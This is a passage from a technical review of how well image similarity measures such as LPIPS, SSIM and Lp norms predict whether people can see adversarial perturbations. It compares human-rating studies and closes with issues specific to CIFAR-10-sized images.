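$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_{l}\frac{1}{w_l h_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\|\hat g_l(x)_{ij}-\hat g_l(x')_{ij}\big\|_2^2}$$

Here *ĝₗ*(*x*)ᵢⱼ is the rescaled list at position (*i*, *j*) of layer *l*, and *wₗ* and *hₗ* are the width and height of that layer's grid. If the list at one position is (3, 4) for the original and (4, 3) for the altered image, rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. If the altered list is instead (6, 8), the distance is zero, because rescaling keeps only the proportions.

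The original LPIPS also multiplies the channels by weights fitted to human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out, and they usually use the outputs of AlexNet's first five layers. These outputs are never negative, so the distance cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2. AlexNet tends to give distances about twice as large as ResNet-50 does. An LPIPS value therefore means little unless the author names the network and the version of LPIPS.

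### Similar pictures with large distances

Sharif and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to show that two pictures can look similar without being close in any of the usual norms. They slightly rotated or shifted photographs. The results looked much the same to a person, but their L2 distances from the originals were at least 15.83 and their L-infinity distances at least 0.87.

An L2 distance of 15.83 is a root-mean-square change of about 73 levels and a PSNR of about 11 dB, far worse than the noise on the imagined frog. It is so large because a norm compares each pixel with whatever now occupies the same place. If a white wing lies against a dark sky, moving the picture by one pixel turns some dark pixels white. (Someone who switched back and forth between the two versions would probably see the picture jump, so this is a case of similarity and not of strict indistinguishability.)

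SSIM can fail too. Sharif and colleagues found that pictures of two different animals scored 0.89. The constants in the formula may be part of the reason. Two windows with the same average value, each varying by 2 levels in completely unrelated ways, score 0.88 because *C*₂ is much larger than the variation in either window. Two photographs with plain backgrounds of similar brightness can therefore get a high average score even if they show different things.

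### Ratings of 360 attacked photographs

These counterexamples prove that the measures can fail, but not how often they fail on real attacks. To find out, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected ratings for *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They cropped 12 ImageNet photographs to 299 by 299 pixels and attacked each one with FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and MIM, a version of BIM that carries momentum between steps. They ran each attack at five settings, producing 360 altered images.

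Eighteen people in a laboratory rated each altered image, shown to the right of its original, from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). Fezza and colleagues then compared the average ratings with the three norms and 15 other measures. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure and the viewers put all the images in the same order. The last column gives the ordinary correlation after fitting a curve that converts each measure to the rating scale.

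| Measure | Rank correlation | Correlation after curve fitting |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 | 0.517 |

Eric Larson and Damon Chandler published MAD, short for "most apparent distortion", in 2010, on the assumption that people use two strategies. When a distortion is faint, people search the picture for it, so MAD estimates its visibility from contrast sensitivity, brightness and masking. When the distortion is obvious, they try to make out the picture behind it, so MAD compares the statistics of both images at several scales and orientations. It then blends the two results, giving the visibility estimate more weight when the distortion is faint.

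In the data from Fezza and colleagues, L2 has a rank correlation of 0.958, the same as PSNR and higher than 13 of the other 14 measures, including SSIM. L2 and PSNR tie because they must rank images of the same size identically. L2 looks worse than PSNR in the last column only because the fitted curve suits decibels better. Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring visible perturbations and that the other measures are a solid alternative, but their data support this only for L-infinity, not for L2.

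L-infinity probably did badly because it measures only the largest change to any pixel value. FGSM's even grain and a mostly faint Carlini-Wagner perturbation can therefore have the same L-infinity distance but look very different. Some settings also put no real limit on the size of the perturbation. For example, BIM's largest *ε* was 3, more than the full range of pixel values whether the software scaled them from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1.

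High correlations were also fairly easy to achieve in this experiment because the changes ranged from invisible to ones that ruined the picture, with *ε* for FGSM going from 0.002 to 0.4. Almost any measure that grows with attack strength will do well over such a range. A correlation of 0.958 doesn't show at what L2 distance a change becomes visible, or whether that distance is the same for different photographs. With only 12 images tested, the small gaps between the best measures might not hold for other photographs.

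The viewers sat about seven times the picture's height away. If "picture" means the photograph and not the screen, each photograph spanned about 8 degrees and its finest stripes had about 18 cycles per degree, close to the 20 for a CIFAR-10 image at native size. Fine grain would have been easier to see from closer up.

### Changes that people can only just see

Sen and colleagues studied the point at which a change first becomes visible, the just-noticeable difference (JND). They used three ImageNet photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat) at 299 by 299 pixels. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. Of the 68 people recruited online, 42 passed all the attention checks.

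Sen and colleagues changed each photograph in ten ways, which they call directions. Two came from FGSM and PGD attacks. For the other eight, they chose a set of pixel values and moved each by the same amount, up if it was below 128 and down otherwise. The sets ranged from a single red value to all 268,203 values in the image.

This design made it possible to test every norm at once. For any *p* above 0, the *p*-norm is

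$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

L2 is the case *p* = 2, and L-infinity is the limit as *p* grows. If *s* values each move by *a* levels, the formula reduces to

$$\|\delta\|_p=a\,s^{1/p}$$

Suppose people notice a change to a given photograph once some *p*-norm reaches a fixed threshold. If two changes each shift the same number of values by *a*, they must then become visible at the same *a*, whatever *p* is. Sen and colleagues tested this by changing 288 red values in the cat photograph. The median participant noticed the change at 62 levels when the values were scattered at random, and at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (*p*-value 9.5 × 10⁻⁶), so no *p*-norm with a fixed threshold can describe what people saw. L0 also fails because it stays at 288 however strong the change is.

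Two results from the panda image support the same conclusion. People noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at a median of 57.5 levels, but at only 31 when the 288 values were the red, green and blue of 96 pixels. That makes sense, since red contributes only about a fifth of a grey pixel's brightness. People also noticed a change to a central square of 101 by 101 pixels at 6 levels, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. No *p*-norm predicts this order, because L-infinity implies the same threshold for both changes and any finite *p* implies that the change to the whole picture should be easier to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that people noticed the edge of the square.

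The method may have made changes easier to see than they would be in a single image. Each key press replaced the image with a slightly more altered version in the same place, so participants might have noticed a flicker. They also knew that a change was coming. There were no trials where the image stayed the same, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, as is the number of participants who stopped too early.

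### Why the 3-norm fitted best

No measure passed, but Sen and colleagues found that the 3-norm came closest and distances between network features did worst. A perfect measure would give the same distance for every just-noticeable change to a photograph, so they compared how much each measure's distances varied, after dividing each distance by the distance from the photograph to a black image.

Two changes to the cat picture show why an intermediate norm might work. The median threshold for noticing a change was 35 levels when it covered 288 values in a small central rectangle, and 12 levels when it covered 30,603 values in a larger square. The larger change involved 106 times as many values, so the threshold should fall by a factor of 10.3 under L2, by 4.7 under the 3-norm, and not at all under L-infinity. It fell by a factor of 2.9, so spreading a change over more of the picture made it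 easier to see, but by less than L2 predicts.

The ranking of similarity measures depends on how their agreement with people is scored. In a later version of the study, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) took the median distance for each of the ten directions and divided the largest by the smallest, a ratio that would be 1 for a perfect measure.

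| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| Network features, Euclidean distance | 512 | 683 | 381 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |

By this test, SSIM is much worse than network features, and L-infinity is the best measure for the panda, though it came last in Fezza and colleagues' experiment. The choice of changes probably explains most of this. When one direction alters a single value and another alters 268,203, any measure that adds up or averages changes over the image will give them very different scores. About half of the participants never noticed the single changed value, and this table leaves out their answers. Ordinary FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner L2 attacks alter much of the picture, so the very large ratios here are weak evidence of how well SSIM or L2 would compare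 those attacks.

The 2020 version also gives examples of how a fixed L-infinity limit of 8 levels fails. The median participant noticed FGSM on the panda at 4 levels, so an attack well within the limit could be visible. But people did not notice the change to the small rectangle on the cat until 35 levels, while the classifier Inception v3 began classifying the cat as a lynx at 20. Both a defender who considered only changes of up to 8 levels and a person checking the picture would miss that attack.

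### The case for LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about network features. They wanted a distance that could limit many kinds of attack at once, so they tested LPIPS on seven attacks, each at three strengths. Online workers saw a clean ImageNet photograph and an altered version in random order, for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them. They then said whether the two were the same or different. The workers gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs.

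| Attack | What it does | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | limits each change to 2, 4 or 8 levels | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | limits the Euclidean length | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | changes the image's JPEG coefficients | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | shifts pixels slightly | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | changes colours throughout the image | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD | limits LPIPS to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
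| LPA | limits LPIPS to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

The percentages are the shares of altered pairs that people called different. People also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so the simple formula for d′ gives about 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5 for L-infinity changes of 2, 4 and 8 levels. This test was probably harder than a side-by-side comparison, because people had to remember the earlier image. Each attack also targeted a classifier trained to resist it, and such training tends to change the form of the perturbation.

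Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance for each attack and strength with the share of people who noticed the perturbation. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet and almost as high with ResNet-50. Even a network with random parameters correlated better than L2 distance, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from comparing local patterns instead of separate pixels.

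### Why the two studies disagree

Sen and colleagues' 2019 study, where network features did poorly, used only the last hidden layer of Inception v3, a list of 2,048 numbers for the whole image, so its result doesn't test LPIPS. By that layer, a network has discarded much of the detail that doesn't help it choose a label. A scatter of red dots may hardly change the list, even if a person can see them. But FGSM and PGD change the image to alter the network's answer, and Sen and colleagues computed both attacks on Inception v3 itself. On the macaw, just-noticeable changes had a median feature distance of 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for PGD.

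LPIPS includes early layers, which keep much more information about edges, colours and their positions. In the human study, AlexNet was also not one of the classifiers under attack, so the 0.94 may not apply when an attacker targets the network that computes the distance.

The two studies also tested different kinds of changes. Eight of Sen and colleagues' ten perturbation directions were artificial, including single dots and solid rectangles, while all of Laidlaw and colleagues' changes came from attacks that can alter most of the picture. A measure that agrees with people about such attacks could still fail badly on a single coloured dot.

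The tests also set different standards. Sen and colleagues held visibility constant, at the point where people just noticed the change, and checked whether the distance stayed constant too. Laidlaw and colleagues included changes that people spotted in 6% to 75% of answers, and checked whether more visible attacks had larger distances on average. Making an attack stronger usually increases both visibility and distance, so a measure can correlate highly with visibility without having one reliable threshold for it. The very strong distortions in Fezza and colleagues' study would have raised its correlations even more.

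Laidlaw and colleagues gave PPGD and LPA the same LPIPS limits, but at a limit of 0.5, people noticed PPGD's changes 9% of the time and LPA's 27% of the time. PPGD may not always have used its full allowance. Even so, attacks that keep LPIPS at or below 0.5 can differ threefold in how often people notice them.

The 0.94 is also based on only 21 averages. Averaging over many photographs hides differences between them, such as how much texture they have. The result is good evidence that LPIPS can rank attacks by visibility, but much weaker evidence that it can predict whether someone will see the change in a particular image.

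### Fooling the measures themselves

Small changes to an image can greatly alter the output of a similarity measure built from a neural network, just as they can with a classifier. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this with sets containing a reference image and two distorted versions of it. They kept 12,227 sets in which all the human judges had agreed which version was closer to the reference. They then attacked that version until the measure rated the other one as closer.

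The PGD attack could change each value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or just under 4 of the 256 levels. For each measure, the table counts successful attacks only among the sets that the measure ranked correctly before the attack.

| Measure | Agreed with people before the attack | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92% | 78% | 82% |
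| LPIPS with VGG | 90% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% |
| L2 | 80% | 24% | 43% |

LPIPS agreed with people more often than L2 on ordinary distortions, but it was much easier to fool with PGD. DISTS, a network-based measure from 2020 that compares texture as well as structure, combined high agreement with good resistance to PGD, though not to the one-pixel attack. Ghildyal and Liu judged the perturbations imperceptible based on the size of the changes and their own inspection, and did not ask new observers. This evidence is weaker for the one-pixel changes, since people can sometimes spot an isolated dot.

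Images designed to fool LPIPS can also fool newer similarity measures. The strongest combined attack tested shifted pixels slightly and then added 20 steps of PGD, all aimed at LPIPS with AlexNet. It reversed 43% of the correct answers from LPIPS with VGG, 33% from DISTS and 39% from PIM, a 2020 measure trained on video frames. Two measures from 2022 did better, with 21% reversed for Swin-IQA, which uses a transformer, and 13% for the AlexNet version of ST-LPIPS, which tolerates small shifts. The attack did not target either of these two directly, so the figures don't show how well they would resist one that did.

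These attacks make an image's measured distance from the reference larger than the difference people see. The opposite error, where an obvious change has a small measured distance, matters more for a claim of invisibility. An attacker who uses LPIPS as a limit is effectively searching for changes whose visibility LPIPS underestimates. This may be why people noticed LPA more often than PPGD at the same limit.

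*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 216,000 adversarial images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. The images are 256 by 256 pixels, and the paper reports their distances from the unaltered versions as averages over the whole collection.

| Budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

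Eddoubi and colleagues say that a lower LPIPS value is evidence of less measured distortion, but not that people cannot see the change. They therefore do not call any of their perturbations imperceptible, including those at 8/255. Their caution seems right because, at the smallest budget, the average SSIM of 0.85 is lower than the 0.89 that Sharif and colleagues found for images of two different animals, and LPIPS had a standard deviation of 0.07, nearly as large as its average.

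### What applies at 32 by 32 pixels

None of the rating or detection data for SSIM and LPIPS in these studies comes from CIFAR-10. Fezza and colleagues and Sen and colleagues used images with 87 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, and Laidlaw and colleagues showed people only ImageNet photographs. Ghildyal and Liu used patches closer in size, at 64 by 64 pixels, but people judged which of two distorted images looked more like a reference, not whether they could detect a change.

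Image size affects SSIM because SSIM compares images in windows of a fixed size. The 7 by 7 pixel window that Sen and colleagues used covers 2% of the width of a 299-pixel photograph but 22% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, so many CIFAR-10 windows will contain both an object and its background. If half of a window is a dark frog at pixel value 80 and the other half is a smooth leaf at 160, noise of 8 levels gives an SSIM of about 0.98. In a window that contains only leaf, the same noise could give a score near 0.5. The edge between frog and leaf raises the score as texture would, although the noise on the leaf may be easy to see.

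Sharif and colleagues' labelling experiment gives some support for SSIM on images of this size. At the same L2 distance of 6, people labelled far more images correctly when the attack had raised SSIM than when the attack had lowered it. This suggests that SSIM carries information about recognisability that L2 lacks, but the participants did not say whether they saw the changes.

AlexNet was designed for much larger images than those in CIFAR-10. In the common PyTorch version, its first layer turns a 224-pixel image into a 55 by 55 grid, but a CIFAR-10 image gives only a 7 by 7 grid. The next layer has a 3 by 3 grid, and each of the last three layers used for LPIPS has a single position for the whole image. Enlarging the image first restores the larger grids but also changes the LPIPS distance, so researchers need to report whether and how they did this.

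Laidlaw and colleagues avoided some of this by training their robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with an AlexNet that was also trained on CIFAR-10. But the human study had tested distances from networks trained on ImageNet, and the two sets of distances may not be on the same scale. The attacks in their CIFAR-10 tests had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, above the largest LPIPS limit of 1 in the human study. Nobody can tell whether a distance of 1.13 is visible in such small images without showing them to people.
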